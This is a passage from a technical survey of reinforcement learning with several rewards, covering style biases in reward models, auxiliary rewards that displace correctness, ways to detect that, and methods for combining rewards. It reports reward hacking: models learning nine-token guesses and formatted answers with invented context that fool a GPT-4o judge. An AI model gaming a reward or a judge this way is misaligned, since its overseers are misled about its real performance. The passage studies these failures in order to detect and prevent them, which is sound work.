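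An experiment on warmth suggests why ordinary benchmarks can miss such a change. *Verbal tics in frontier language models* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2026) reviews a study in which Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher fine-tuned five models to sound warmer. On tasks where mistakes have serious consequences, the warmer models' error rates were 10 to 30 percentage points higher than those of the original models, but they kept their scores on standard benchmarks. They also affirmed more false beliefs, especially when users expressed sadness. Because the experiment used fine-tuning, it does not show what a small reward for warmth would do. Wu and colleagues also found few comparable measurements for the models available in October 2026, so the current extent of such habits is uncertain.

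### How a style preference enters a reward model

The GPT-4o team knew that it was rewarding user ratings, but a style preference can also enter a reward model through its training examples, as a preference for length can. *From Lists to Emojis* (Zhang, Xiong and colleagues, 2025) tested for style preferences using pairs of responses that were identical except for one feature, such as bold text. The study used 200 pairs for each feature and measured how often a judge preferred the version that had it, counting ties as half. An unbiased judge would score about 50%.

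| Judge or reward model | Bold | Lists | Emojis |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 89.5% | 75.8% | 86.8% |
| Skywork-Critic-Llama-3.1-8B | 99.3% | 88.8% | 97.3% |
| ArmoRM-Llama3-8B | 98.0% | 50.5% | 55.0% |
| FsfairX-Llama-3-8B | 95.5% | 68.5% | 15.0% |

The models used to judge responses differ greatly in their style preferences, so these preferences cannot all reflect what people like. FsfairX strongly disfavoured emojis, while GPT-4 Turbo strongly favoured them. In preference data from human users, the chosen responses contained bold text and lists somewhat more often than the rejected ones, but contained emojis about as often.

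Zhang and colleagues then tested how much biased data it takes to create a preference. They removed every example with the relevant feature from a preference dataset and trained a reward model on the rest. Next, they added a few pairs in which only the preferred response had the feature.

| Biased pairs added, relative to the dataset | Preference for bold | Preference for lists |
|---|---|---|
| None | 57.5% | 51.0% |
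| 0.14% | 61.0% | 71.5% |
| 0.35% | 66.0% | 74.0% |
| 0.70% | 88.0% | 77.5% |

The dataset had at most 71,600 pairs, so 0.7% is about 500 pairs or fewer. About 100 were enough to raise the preference for lists from 51.0% to 71.5%.

The added pairs were unusually informative because their two responses differed only in format, so the reward model could fit the recorded choice only by scoring the preferred format higher. The researchers had also removed the examples that might have weakened this preference. In ordinary data, some good responses are plain and some bad ones have lists, so producing the same effect would probably take more biased examples.

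The policies trained with a biased reward model used the favoured formats much more. In the reward model's data for this test, 0.7% of pairs were biased towards bold text and 1.4% towards lists. The researchers started from a Llama-3-8B model that rarely used bold. They compared PPO with two versions of Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), which trains a model directly on pairs of better and worse responses. The offline version used one set of responses from the starting model, while the iterative version generated new ones as the model changed.

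| Model | Responses with bold | Responses with lists | GSM8K accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before this training | 0.4% | 27.0% | 76.9% |
| Offline DPO | 4.2% | 44.8% | 79.4% |
| Iterative DPO | 26.9% | 55.6% | 80.5% |
| PPO | 22.7% | 46.9% | 73.6% |

Bold text spread most under the two methods that kept generating new responses, as expected from the sampling loop described earlier. But the table has no run with an unbiased reward model, so some of the increase might have happened without the bias. In a separate offline experiment, even a reward model trained without the biased pairs increased the use of both formats. Accuracy on arithmetic rose in two runs and fell in one, so the spread of formatting did not by itself make the models worse at mathematics.

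Deleting all examples with bold text or lists made the reward model nearly neutral, but it removed 57% of the training pairs and made the model less accurate at judging responses. Giving the reward model separate outputs for quality and for the unwanted feature, as *ODIN* does, worked better. This reduced the preference for bold from 89.0% to 50.5% and for lists from 92.5% to 53.0%, with little or no loss of accuracy in judging chat, safety and reasoning.

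### A judge that accepted well-formatted wrong answers

A style can earn reward even when the only declared reward is for correctness. Su (2026), in *When the Judge Gets Played*, describes an accident during experiments with four models and four mixtures of training data. One of the 16 runs trained Qwen3-4B with GRPO on HotpotQA, whose questions require combining facts. GPT-4o compared each answer with a reference answer and gave a reward of 1 if it judged the answer correct and 0 otherwise.

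Around step 400, the model's score on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions it had never trained on, began to climb from about 5% to about 95%. Its score on HotpotQA rose from about 30% to about 95% in the same period. GPT-4o graded both tests and the training responses, so a mistake in its grading would raise all the scores together.

Su then checked 150 SimpleQA answers from the end of training. The judge accepted 31.3% of them, far below the peak of the training curve, and the post does not explain the difference. Only 6.7% of all the answers contained the reference answer, and 85% of those judged correct did not. The untrained model had included the reference answer in 8.0% of its responses, so the training had not improved its knowledge. The judge was consistent, accepting an average of 33.1% over five repeated assessments of the same answers, with a standard deviation of 0.9 points.

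The trained model learned to write long responses with headings, bold text and bullet points. On HotpotQA, 59% of its responses had headings, compared with at most 22% in any other run, and 55% included a made-up section of "key context". To test whether this presentation affected the judge, Su asked GPT-4o, and then GPT-5, to reformat answers from several models without changing their content. The table shows the share of SimpleQA answers that the judge accepted.

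| Model | Original answers | Reformatted by GPT-4o | Reformatted by GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, untrained | 5.3% | 17.3% | 20.0% |
| Trained on HotpotQA only | 31.3% | 41.3% | 30.0% |
| Trained on a mixture of tasks | 4.7% | 16.7% | 22.0% |

Reformatting more than tripled the scores of the untrained model and the one trained on a mixture. This is strong evidence that presentation influenced the judge, unless the reformatting models also corrected some answers. They may occasionally have done so, since Su reports no check for the reference answers after reformatting. Formatting explains only part of the trained model's advantage, because the other models' reformatted answers still scored about ten points lower than its original ones. The invented context and greater length may account for some of the rest.

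The judge's mistakes acted as an auxiliary reward for headings and bullet points inside the correctness reward, and this style carried over to questions outside the training data. Because no one had declared a separate reward for style, there was no weight that designers could lower.

Su replaced the judge's long instructions, which contained worked examples and rules for special cases, with a five-line prompt asking only whether the two answers meant the same thing. The problem did not return in many later runs. This is encouraging but inconclusive, because 15 of the original 16 runs had not developed the problem under the old judge either.

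## How to detect an auxiliary reward that has taken over

The faulty judge in the last section was easy to notice because it raised a score from about 5% to about 95% on questions outside the training data. Most takeovers are harder to notice, and a chart of the total reward can look normal throughout. A team can look for them before training, in the training log, through comparison runs, and with measurements not used in the reward.

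### A short trial of each reward

Before the main run, Li and colleagues train a separate copy of the starting model on each reward alone for 300 steps and measure how far each copy has moved. Each of these trials uses a batch of 32 instead of 256, so it needs about 7.5% as many samples as one of their 500-step runs.

They measure the movement by the reverse KL divergence per token. Let π₀ be the starting model and π_T the trained copy. The trained copy answers 256 held-out prompts, and the researchers average over all the tokens it writes:

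KL_rev = mean of log( π_T(token) / π₀(token) )

If the two models are identical, the result is 0. A value of 3 means the copy's tokens are typically about 20 times as likely under the copy as under the starting model (e³ ≈ 20).

Forward KL instead averages log(π₀/π_T) over responses written by the starting model. It detects new behaviours poorly, because the starting model hardly ever produces them. Suppose training raises the probability of a bare guess to 50% and scales down the probability of every other response by the same factor. The reverse KL for a whole response is 2.8 if the starting model guessed once in a thousand responses, and 6.2 if it guessed once in a million. The forward KL is 0.69 (log 2) in both cases, because ordinary responses have lost half their probability, and their loss is the same wherever that probability went. Li and colleagues prove more generally that if a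 new behaviour takes a share ε of the responses and the rest keep their proportions, forward KL cannot exceed −log(1 − ε).

The table shows the reverse KL per token in their trials. The last two columns divide the auxiliary reward's drift by that of correctness.

| Model and auxiliary reward | Auxiliary alone | Correctness alone | Ratio, reverse KL | Ratio, forward KL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7B, under 200 tokens | 3.47 | 0.29 | 12.0 | 1.0 |
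| 1.7B, negative answer | 4.25 | 0.18 | 23.4 | 2.8 |
| 1.7B, program under 60 ms | 0.82 | 0.069 | 11.9 | 5.2 |
| 1.7B, program under 3 ms | 1.11 | 0.069 | 16.2 | 5.2 |
| 4B, under 200 tokens | 4.18 | 1.01 | 4.2 | 0.2 |
| 4B, negative answer | 1.46 | 0.52 | 2.8 | 1.4 |
| 4B, program under 60 ms | 0.69 | 0.040 | 17.3 | 10.0 |
| 4B, program under 3 ms | 0.82 | 0.040 | 20.6 | 13.2 |

The auxiliary rewards moved the models 2.8 to 23 times as far as the correctness reward did in mathematics, and 12 to 21 times as far in code. An auxiliary reward may therefore have taken over if it moves the model several times as far as the primary reward does. Forward KL would not have flagged the brevity reward on either model, and on the 4B model it would have flagged correctness instead.

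The smaller ratios deserve some caution. Each model's two values for correctness in mathematics differ by a factor of 1.6 for the 1.7B model and 1.9 for the 4B model. If each pair comes from repeated runs of the same training, chance alone could produce a ratio not far below 2.8.

The brevity results also depend on dividing drift by response length. With responses of 9 tokens after brevity training and 300 after correctness training, the 1.7B model's drift per response would be about 31 for brevity and 87 for correctness, which reverses their order.

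A trial can miss a bad behaviour that is already common, because a copy that fully adopts it has a low reverse KL. In Li and colleagues' three-action model, this reverse KL is −log *p*, where *p* is the behaviour's starting probability. It is 6.9 for a behaviour that starts at 0.1% but only 0.69 for one that starts at 50%.

Small verbal habits are also hard to see in an average over all tokens. If a model learns to insert one odd word every 500 tokens, where the starting model gave that word a probability of one in 100,000, this adds about ln(100,000)/500 = 0.023 per token, less than the smallest drift for correctness in the table. For such habits, it is more useful to compare rewards for responses with and without the word, as OpenAI did in its audit of creature words.

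The trials also leave out the declared weight, so they identify rewards that could take over but cannot predict whether a given combination will fail. In the 4B model, the negative-answer reward had a ratio of 2.8 and the brevity reward had a ratio of 4.2. At a tenth of the total weight, the brevity reward took over within 500 steps, but the negative-answer reward did not.

### Logging the rewards separately

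During training, a team should log the mean of each reward, and the mean of the auxiliary reward separately for right and wrong answers. It should also log the standard deviation of each weighted reward within groups, which, by the correlation formula given earlier, determines that reward's influence in groups with both right and wrong answers. The shares of groups with all right answers and with all wrong answers indicate how often only the auxiliary reward can affect the update.

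In the takeovers Li and colleagues reported, the auxiliary rate climbed first, and then correctness fell. The total reward kept rising because the two rewards had equal weights and the auxiliary reward rose by more than the correctness reward fell. When the auxiliary weight is low, the total can instead fall during a takeover, because the lost accuracy can lower the total by more than the auxiliary reward raises it.

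The share of responses that earn both rewards is a misleading measure of success. In the equal-weight brevity runs, it rose from 0.6% to 11.9% for the 1.7B model and from 0.3% to 20.7% for the 4B model. With training on correctness alone, it reached 4.3% and 11.8%. The models that guessed in nine tokens scored higher than the ones that had learned to solve problems because every correct guess was also short enough to earn both rewards.

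Measuring the length reward separately for right and wrong answers avoids this mistake. If the model is learning to solve problems more briefly, the reward should rise mainly among right answers. If it rises faster among wrong ones, the model is probably giving up on problems. Samples should then be read to check, since the model may instead be cutting short attempts that would have failed anyway.

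Correctness should be measured on a fixed set of held-out problems, because training batches vary in difficulty. Li and colleagues put the noise in their held-out scores at about two percentage points, so a smaller dip at one checkpoint is weak evidence that correctness has fallen.

A run that mixes tasks needs a separate log for each task. In one of the mixed runs by Leng and colleagues, the share of groups in which every response earned the maximum primary reward rose from 3% to 20% for instruction following and fell from 5% to 2% for code. Writing had almost no such groups. An average over all four tasks would have hidden the change.

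While correctness is still rising, damage from an auxiliary reward may not be visible even in a good log, because the log cannot show how much further correctness would have risen without that reward.

### How closely the update follows the primary reward

The cosine between the advantages and the primary reward measures how well they agree. Let A_i be a response's advantage and z_i its primary reward after group normalization. Then

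cos = Σ A_i z_i / √( Σ A_i² · Σ z_i² )

with the sums over every response in the batch. A value of 1 means that the update favours exactly the responses the primary reward favours, and 0 means that the two are unrelated.

The sums run over the whole batch because a unanimous group has no cosine of its own, since every z_i in it is zero. Averaging one cosine per group would therefore leave out the groups where the auxiliary reward affects the advantages most. In the earlier pool of problems, 74% of groups were unanimous. If a tiny length reward determined all the advantages in those groups, the average over mixed groups would be close to 1, but the cosine for the whole batch would be √0.26 ≈ 0.51.

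Leng and colleagues calculated this cosine for the writing task, where the primary reward is the share of listed criteria that a judge model considers met. They compared GDPO, which normalizes each reward separately, with CONCUR, their method for keeping auxiliary rewards subordinate. On all three models, the cosine over the last 20 steps was at most 0.76 under GDPO and at least 0.92 under CONCUR. The primary reward also rose more under CONCUR, which suggests that the lower cosine under GDPO reflected a loss of progress.

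A low cosine does not reveal where the disagreement lies. For that, Leng and colleagues divide an auxiliary reward's influence into three shares. Consider an invented group of four programs, with length scores measured from the group's mean:

| Program | Tests passed | Length score | Closest scores that respect the test order | Also equal among programs that pass everything |
|---|---|---|---|---|
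| A | 100% | +2 | +2 | +1 |
| B | 100% | 0 | +0.5 | +1 |
| C | 50% | +1 | +0.5 | +1 |
| D | 0% | −3 | −3 | −3 |
| Sum of squares | | 14 | 13.5 | 12 |

Program B passes more tests than C but has a lower length score. The smallest correction replaces both scores with their average, 0.5. This lowers the sum of squares from 14 to 13.5, so 0.5/14 = 3.6% of the length reward's influence goes against the order of the primary reward. In the last column, A and B must also receive equal scores because both have the maximum primary reward. That removes another 1.5/14 = 10.7%, the influence at the ceiling. The remaining 85.7% agrees with the primary reward, and Leng and colleagues call it "kept".

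The next table gives these shares for GDPO on Qwen3-4B-Base, averaged over the first and last 20 steps. Its cosine is between each auxiliary reward and the primary reward, so it differs from the cosine for the advantages.

| Task and auxiliary reward | Cosine | Against the order | At the ceiling | Kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, length | 0.89 → 0.89 | 0% → 0% | 19% → 19% | 81% → 81% |
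| Code, length | 0.85 → 0.79 | 3% → 3% | 9% → 4% | 88% → 93% |
| Instructions, length | 0.75 → 0.48 | 4% → 5% | 5% → 18% | 91% → 77% |
| Writing, length | 0.51 → 0.04 | 29% → 60% | 0% → 0% | 71% → 40% |
| Writing, reward model | 0.67 → 0.15 | 22% → 51% | 0% → 0% | 78% → 49% |

In mathematics, wrong answers cannot earn the length reward, so it never ranks them above right ones. The problem arises only among right answers, which all have the maximum score for correctness and are therefore ranked by length alone. In writing, the auxiliary rewards mostly matched the judge's criteria at first but were nearly unrelated to them by the end.

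The rise in the share against the order during training, from 29% to 60%, is more useful than the 60% figure alone. A share of 60% does not mean that the length reward worked against good writing, because random scores would give an expected share of 75% in a group of eight with eight different primary rewards.

No fixed threshold for the share of an auxiliary reward's influence that comes at the ceiling separates harmless cases from harmful ones. For the length reward, that share was 19% in mathematics and 18% in instruction following. But when Leng and colleagues removed the auxiliary rewards, mathematics improved by 7.9 points, while instruction following got slightly worse.

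### Comparison runs

The most direct test of whether an auxiliary reward causes harm is to train again from the same starting model, with the same data and number of steps, but with the auxiliary weight set to zero. The table shows how average benchmark scores changed when Leng and colleagues did this with GDPO.

| Model | Mathematics | Code | Instructions | Writing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Base | +7.9 | +1.8 | −0.6 | −5.3 |
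| Qwen3-8B-Base | +8.9 | +1.1 | −3.5 | −4.6 |
| OLMo-3-7B | +9.2 | +7.7 | +2.3 | −8.7 |

The auxiliary rewards substantially harmed performance in mathematics but improved writing. An average over all the benchmarks would have hidden this. For Qwen3-4B-Base, that average rose by only 2.4 points.

The experiment removed every length reward and the writing reward model together, so it does not show which of them helped with writing. The reward model is more likely to have helped, because among responses that met at least half the criteria, it agreed with the judge's ranking slightly more often than it reversed that ranking. The length reward reversed the ranking slightly more often than it agreed with it.

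The comparison has to start from the original model. Setting the weight to zero halfway through a run can make a harmful reward look harmless, because the damage may persist. In the earlier experiment with an automatically adjusted weight, the models kept guessing long after the brevity reward had disappeared. Halving the weight is also a weak test, since it produced only small gains for Leng and colleagues.

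A zero-weight run changes two things at once. It removes the preference for, say, shorter answers, and it also removes the variation that the auxiliary reward added to unanimous groups, which otherwise produce no update. *Self-Improvement with Auxiliary Rewards* proposes a control that separates these effects. The program calculates the auxiliary scores as usual and then shuffles them among the responses in each group that agree with the majority answer:

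b_i(shuffled) = b_π(i)

where π is a random reordering. The group keeps exactly the same set of rewards, with the same mean, standard deviation and advantages, but the scores no longer have anything to do with the responses that receive them. If one of eight correct responses is slightly too long, some response still gets an advantage of −2.47, but the long one gets it only an eighth of the time.

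If training with shuffled scores has the same effect as training with real ones, the effect came from the added variation. If only the real scores shorten the answers or lower accuracy, the cause is what the reward measures. When wrong answers can also earn the auxiliary reward, it would make sense to shuffle the scores of right and wrong answers separately, so that each group keeps its average score.

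The paper's main results use a cruder control, which replaces the auxiliary scores with random numbers that do not reproduce the ties and spread of the real scores. On CriticBench, a test of whether a model can tell right answers from wrong ones, the auxiliary reward raised accuracy by 1.24 percentage points compared with ordinary training, but by 0.00 compared with random scores. Without the control, the researchers might have credited the improvement to their measure of reasoning patterns.

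On the four mathematics and science benchmarks where the auxiliary reward had raised results by about two points, random scores raised them by only 0.49, so the content of the scores may have mattered there. The evidence is weak, however, because on the three benchmarks that the model had not trained on, the auxiliary reward's advantage over random scores was 1.23 points, with a 95% confidence interval (−0.06 to 2.54) that includes zero.

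These comparisons take a lot of compute because each one needs another full training run. They also use the same evaluation as the original run, so they cannot detect a mistake in that evaluation.

### Evaluation with independent tools

If a judge model provides a reward, a second judge from another model family should score the same responses. Leng and colleagues used a Gemma model as the judge in training and a Qwen model as the second judge. GDPO training raised the writing score of Qwen3-4B-Base by 28.4 points according to the first judge and by 19.5 according to the second. Judges may use the scale differently, so a smaller gain from the second does not prove that the model overfitted to the first. It is more worrying if the two judges rank training runs differently.

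Adding a second judge exposes only the errors that it does not share with the first. In this case, both judges scored the writing lower without the auxiliary rewards. For Qwen3-4B-Base, the score fell by 5.3 points with the first judge and 10.2 with the second. But the second judge was not fully independent either, because it and the reward model that Leng and colleagues removed were both Qwen-based and may favour similar prose.

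When the suspected fault is verbosity, the team can correct win rates for length. One way is to fit

P(new model wins) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(a + b·ΔL)))

to many comparisons, where ΔL is how many tokens longer the new model's answer is. The length-controlled win rate is the predicted rate at ΔL = 0. Suppose that the new model's answers are 100 tokens longer and it wins 60% of the time. If *a* is 0.1 and *b* is 0.003, the corrected rate is only 52.5%, so most of its lead is associated with length. Length-Controlled AlpacaEval, an automatic evaluator that Leng and colleagues cite, is meant to remove this kind of bias. A correction for length does not remove a preference for headings or bold text, and it can also discount useful detail.

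For tasks with definite answers, the weak point is often the rule that extracts the answer from the response. The small open experiment with Qwen2.5-0.5B, discussed in the section on format rewards, compared three such rules on 500 responses. A judge model, whose judgements had matched a human's on 48 of 50 answers, identified the final answer in each response. By this measure, 28.0% of the responses were correct.

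| Extraction rule | Precision | Recall | F1 | Measured accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Last number in the response | 0.962 | 0.914 | 0.938 | 26.6% |
| Right number anywhere in the response | 0.703 | 0.964 | 0.813 | 38.4% |
| Number inside the answer tags | 0.957 | 0.314 | 0.473 | 9.2% |

Precision is the share of responses the rule marked correct that were correct, recall is the share of correct responses that the rule marked correct, and F1 combines the two. So the same responses could appear to be 9% or 38% correct.

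This matters most when the training reward uses the same rule as the accuracy measure. In one run, the reward required the right number inside the tags. Accuracy by that rule rose from 10.0% to 27.0%, while use of the tags rose from 41.7% to 89.0%. If tagged answers had been no more accurate than before, the extra tags alone would have raised measured accuracy to 21.3%, accounting for about two thirds of the gain. When the judge model scored 50 test problems, the trained model solved 24 (48%) and the untrained model 23 (46%).

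The method of generating answers also has to stay the same. Another run rewarded the model when the last number was correct. Its accuracy on randomly sampled responses rose from 26.5% to 32.5%. But when the model always chose its most likely next token, the judge found that it solved 32% of the 50 problems, down from 46% before training. These are single runs and small tests, but a team that switched methods between checkpoints could easily report the wrong conclusion.

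### An invented training log

The following log is invented. A team trains a model on mathematics with GRPO, sampling eight answers per problem. A right answer earns 1, and any answer under 300 tokens, right or wrong, earns an extra 0.1.

| Step | Total reward | Right | Short | Short, among right | Short, among wrong | Groups all right | Groups all wrong | Cosine |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
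| 0 | 0.407 | 40% | 7% | 10% | 5% | 18% | 30% | 0.85 |
| 100 | 0.538 | 52% | 18% | 20% | 15% | 28% | 24% | 0.73 |
| 200 | 0.594 | 55% | 44% | 35% | 55% | 32% | 26% | 0.65 |
| 300 | 0.609 | 54% | 69% | 55% | 85% | 34% | 30% | 0.62 |
| 400 | 0.559 | 47% | 89% | 80% | 97% | 30% | 38% | 0.70 |

The cosine is between the advantages and correctness, and its values assume that short answers are spread evenly over groups of the same kind.

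By step 100, the cosine has already dropped because more unanimous groups contain both short and long answers. The run otherwise looks healthy, since accuracy has risen by 12 percentage points and right answers are short more often than wrong ones are.

By step 200, the total reward and accuracy have both risen, but 55% of wrong answers are short, compared with 35% of right ones. The model has probably begun to guess on hard problems. This is the time to pause the run and read some of the short wrong answers.

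A team that watched only the total reward would continue training, and at step 300 it would see the highest value so far. Accuracy has fallen by a point, which could be noise. The increase in short answers added 0.025 to the total and the drop in accuracy subtracted 0.010, so the improvement comes entirely from brevity.

By step 400, accuracy has clearly fallen, and more groups contain only wrong answers. The cosine has nevertheless risen from 0.62 to 0.70. This is because 97% of wrong answers are now short, so most all-wrong groups no longer vary in length and produce no update. The cosine is lowest while a behaviour is spreading and can rise again once the behaviour is nearly universal, so a rise does not necessarily mean the problem has gone away.

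The team now retrains the original model with the brevity weight set to zero. If that run reaches 61% by step 400, the brevity reward has lowered the score by about 14 percentage points. The checkpoint from step 200 would not be a safe substitute for this run, because its 55% is below what the model could have reached and the model has already learned to guess.

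## Ways of combining rewards that keep the primary reward in charge

Setting a harmful auxiliary reward's weight to zero also removes the benefit the reward was meant to bring. Leng and colleagues removed their length rewards and a reward model for writing, and mathematics scores rose by 8 to 9 points while writing scores fell by 5 to 9. Researchers have proposed several ways to keep an auxiliary reward while limiting its influence. Some change how the algorithm normalizes rewards or which groups it learns from, and others change which responses can earn the auxiliary reward.

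### Normalizing each reward separately

Under ordinary GRPO, the reward that varies most within a group has the most influence on the update. Ichihara and colleagues correct this in their method, MO-GRPO, by normalizing each reward before adding them up:

A_i = Σ_k (r_ik − r̄_k) / s_k

Here r_ik is reward k for response i, and r̄_k and s_k are that reward's mean and standard deviation in the group. If K rewards are unrelated, each now has a correlation of 1/√K with the advantage. For the two random rewards with standard deviations of 1 and 5, the correlations change from 0.20 and 0.98 to 0.71 each. The units also no longer matter, so scoring readability from 0 to 100 instead of 0 to 1 gives the same advantage.

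This fixed the translation failure described earlier. Llama's BLEURT score ended at 0.66, slightly above its level before training, and the judge preferred its translations to those of the untrained model 68.8% of the time, almost twice as often as under GRPO. The judge rated MO-GRPO above GRPO in all five combinations of model and language. However, the Japanese became only slightly more readable, with Llama's score rising from 0.67 to 0.69.

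GDPO, which Liu and colleagues proposed a few months later, multiplies each normalized reward by its declared weight. It also normalizes the sums over the whole batch, so that advantages do not grow as designers add rewards.

Liu and colleagues were concerned that GRPO loses information. For example, if two responses are scored on two rewards, each worth 0 or 1, and the first response earns neither, GRPO gives them advantages of −0.71 and +0.71 whether the second earns one reward or both. GDPO gives the same advantages when the second earns one reward, but doubles them to −1.41 and +1.41 when it earns both. GDPO does not preserve every distinction. If each of three responses earns exactly one of the two rewards and the rewards are weighted equally, the normalized scores cancel and all the advantages are zero. Their paper wrongly presents such a group as one where GDPO gives nonzero advantages.

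The table compares the two methods at equal weights. The tool-calling results are averages of five training runs that rewarded correct calls and the required format. The AIME runs rewarded correctness and responses of up to 4,000 tokens.

| Model and measure | Before training | GRPO | GDPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, correct tool calls | 17.9% | 30.2% | 32.8% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, correct format | 4.7% | 76.3% | 80.7% |
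| DeepSeek-R1-1.5B, AIME accuracy | 29.8% | 23.1% | 29.4% |
| DeepSeek-R1-7B, AIME accuracy | 55.4% | 50.2% | 53.1% |
| Qwen3-4B, AIME accuracy | 63.7% | 54.6% | 56.9% |

GDPO did better than GRPO in every row, but none of the three models fully regained its original accuracy on AIME.

Separate normalization has a serious weakness, because it enlarges differences in the auxiliary reward even when they are trivial or rare. Suppose that four of eight answers are right and only one answer, a wrong one, is short. If the two rewards have equal weight, the short answer gets −0.94 for being wrong and +2.47 for being short, about 1.5 in total. Each right answer gets +0.94 for being right and −0.35 for not being short, about 0.6 in total. The update favours the short wrong answer most, whereas ordinary GRPO would give it the same advantage as the right answers.

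Li and colleagues found that MO-GRPO did not prevent takeovers. With the brevity reward, both Qwen models ended up giving nine-token answers. The 4B model's pass@4 was 0.217, no better than with GRPO. In the code experiments, all four MO-GRPO runs ended below the untrained models.

Their three-action model suggests that separate normalization protects the primary reward least on hard problems, where the primary action succeeds less often. If that action succeeds 90% of the time, MO-GRPO can preserve it when at least 18% of responses earn both rewards. At a success rate of 80%, the threshold rises to 49%. At 75% or below, the auxiliary action could displace the primary one at every share of such responses tested, up to 60%.

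A low weight might make GDPO much safer, because its weights do not cancel in unanimous groups. In the earlier pool of 3,000 problems, a length reward with a weight of 0.05 would, by calculation only, account for about 1% of the total squared advantages, compared with about 74% under GRPO. The lowest positive weight that Liu and colleagues tested was 0.25. Leng and colleagues tested only 0.5, which recovered little of the lost accuracy in mathematics.

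### Discarding unanimous groups

DAPO avoids the cancellation with dynamic sampling, which drops groups whose answers are all correct or all wrong and samples other prompts to replace them. An auxiliary reward then influences only groups in which correctness also varies.

Chang and colleagues combined DAPO with their narrower length penalty, which applies only to what a model writes after it has settled on an answer. The penalty doesn't apply to the work before that point, so it puts little pressure on the model to skip that work. On MATH-500 problems, a small DeepSeek model kept its first complete answer 95.8% of the time, which suggests that most of the later checking didn't change the answer.

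Averaged over five mathematics datasets, the 1.5B model's responses became 52.8% shorter and its accuracy rose by 16.3%. For the 7B model, the figures were 56.7% and 11.5%. Some of the accuracy gain may come from responses that were previously cut off before they finished. When the original 1.5B model was still reasoning after 8,192 tokens, its reasoning already contained the right answer 23.2% of the time. The reported models used both the narrower penalty and DAPO, so these results do not show how much the filtering contributed.

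Filtering does not change the balance between rewards in mixed groups. Liu and colleagues already used it in their mathematics experiments, which followed DLER, an earlier recipe for training with length penalties. The experiments used three features of DAPO: dynamic sampling (the filtering step), higher clipping thresholds and a loss that weights all tokens equally. Higher clipping thresholds let an update raise the probability of a rare response further, and equal weighting removes the hidden length term in GRPO's loss. None of these features reduces the weight of brevity relative to correctness, and the models still learned the easy length reward first.

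A filter's effect also depends on which scores it compares. If it drops a group only when the total rewards are identical, it keeps groups whose answers are all correct but differ in length, and those are the groups that cause the problem. Leng and colleagues dropped a group only when every component of the reward was identical across its answers, so many all-correct groups remained in their training.

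Even a correct filter discards the problems that the model always solves, where shorter answers would probably do the least harm. It can also discard a lot of data, as it did in Wang's experiment with household tasks.

### Penalties that adapt to difficulty or success

Some length penalties, such as the Adaptive Length Penalty, are stronger on easy problems than on hard ones. Another method that Chang and colleagues review sets the coefficient by comparing the model's accuracy with a reference model's.

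Under GRPO, however, any nonzero coefficient that is the same for the whole group cancels when the answers are all right or all wrong. If the coefficient on the length penalty is proportional to the share of right answers, it is zero when all eight answers are wrong, so the penalty has no effect. But if the designer sets even a tiny minimum coefficient, normalization restores the penalty to full strength.

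Adapting the length target to each problem is not enough either. In experiments by Leng and colleagues, length rewards with per-problem targets still lowered mathematics scores. They based each target on the length of the untrained model's successful answers. Answers up to the target length received the full length reward, which fell to zero at twice that length.

*Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs* instead multiplies the primary reward by a factor that falls with length:

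R = R_P / (1 + α·L/L̄)

Here L is the response's length, L̄ is the group's average length, and α sets the strength of the penalty. With α = 0.25, a correct answer of average length gets a reward of 0.80, one twice as long gets 0.67, and a wrong answer gets 0 at any length.

The paper compares this with adding a length score S to the reward, with coefficient λ. Let μ_P and μ_S be the group means of R_P and S. Before division by the standard deviation, the two forms give

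Sum: (R_P − μ_P) + λ(S − μ_S)

Product: R_P(S − μ_S) + μ_S(R_P − μ_P) − Cov(R_P, S)

When the length term is added to the primary reward, a given reduction in length raises the total by the same amount for every response. When the two are multiplied, the increase is proportional to the response's primary reward, so a poor response gains little from being short. The idea is the same as rewarding brevity only in successful answers, but it also works for tasks where quality is a matter of degree.

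The formula has three limits:

- If all responses have the same positive quality, whether high or low, normalization still magnifies their differences in length. The paper's filter removes such groups only if the quality is the maximum.
- A short response can outrank a better one. With α = 0.25, a response with a quality of 0.8 and half the average length earns 0.71, while one with a quality of 0.9 and 1.5 times the average length earns 0.65.
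- The primary reward must not be negative, or multiplying by a smaller factor would make long bad answers score higher than short ones. Many reward models produce negative scores, so designers would have to rescale them first.

The table gives results after 800 training steps. The penalty in the third and fourth rows applies only to correct answers and depends on how a response's length compares with the group's.

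| Training | AIME 2024 accuracy | AIME 2024 tokens | MATH-500 accuracy | MATH-500 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | 41.0% | 12,885 | 87.2% | 5,788 |
| Truncation at 8,000 tokens | 34.8% | 6,684 | 87.6% | 2,918 |
| Penalty on correct answers, coefficient 0.01 | 41.4% | 9,544 | 76.0% | 1,349 |
| Penalty on correct answers, coefficient 0.2 | 41.3% | 10,412 | 60.5% | 1,265 |
| Multiplicative reward | 44.0% | 8,760 | 88.7% | 2,405 |

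The multiplicative reward cut length by 32% on AIME and 58% on MATH-500 with no loss of accuracy. Accuracy on AIME rose by three points, but this could be noise because the test has only 30 problems.

Even with a coefficient of 0.01, the penalty on correct answers lowered the score on the easier benchmark by 11 points but did not lower the AIME score. This pattern is expected if a small penalty has a large effect in groups where every answer is right. The larger coefficient lowered performance more, so the coefficient had not cancelled out in every group.

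### Paying the auxiliary reward only for success

Gating pays the auxiliary reward only to responses that have earned the primary one. For rewards of 0 or 1, Li and colleagues use

R = R_P(1 + λR_A) / (1 + λ)

With λ = 1, a wrong answer earns 0, a right but long answer 0.5, and a right and short answer 1. A short wrong answer has the lowest reward in its group, so its advantage is never positive. Li and colleagues prove for their three-action model that GRPO then drives the probability of the primary action to 1 from any starting point and for any positive λ. The proof assumes that attempts at the primary task sometimes succeed and that the rewards are not perfectly compatible. Like the theorem about takeovers, it gives no upper bound on how long this takes.

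The table shows the results for a brevity reward for responses under 200 tokens.

| Model and rewards | pass@4 | Mean tokens | Right and short |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7B, correctness only | 0.481 | 328 | 4.3% |
| 1.7B, equal sum | 0.138 | 9 | 11.9% |
| 1.7B, gated | 0.453 | 220 | 16.4% |
| 4B, correctness only | 0.634 | 310 | 11.8% |
| 4B, equal sum | 0.220 | 9 | 20.7% |
| 4B, gated | 0.581 | 175 | 33.2% |

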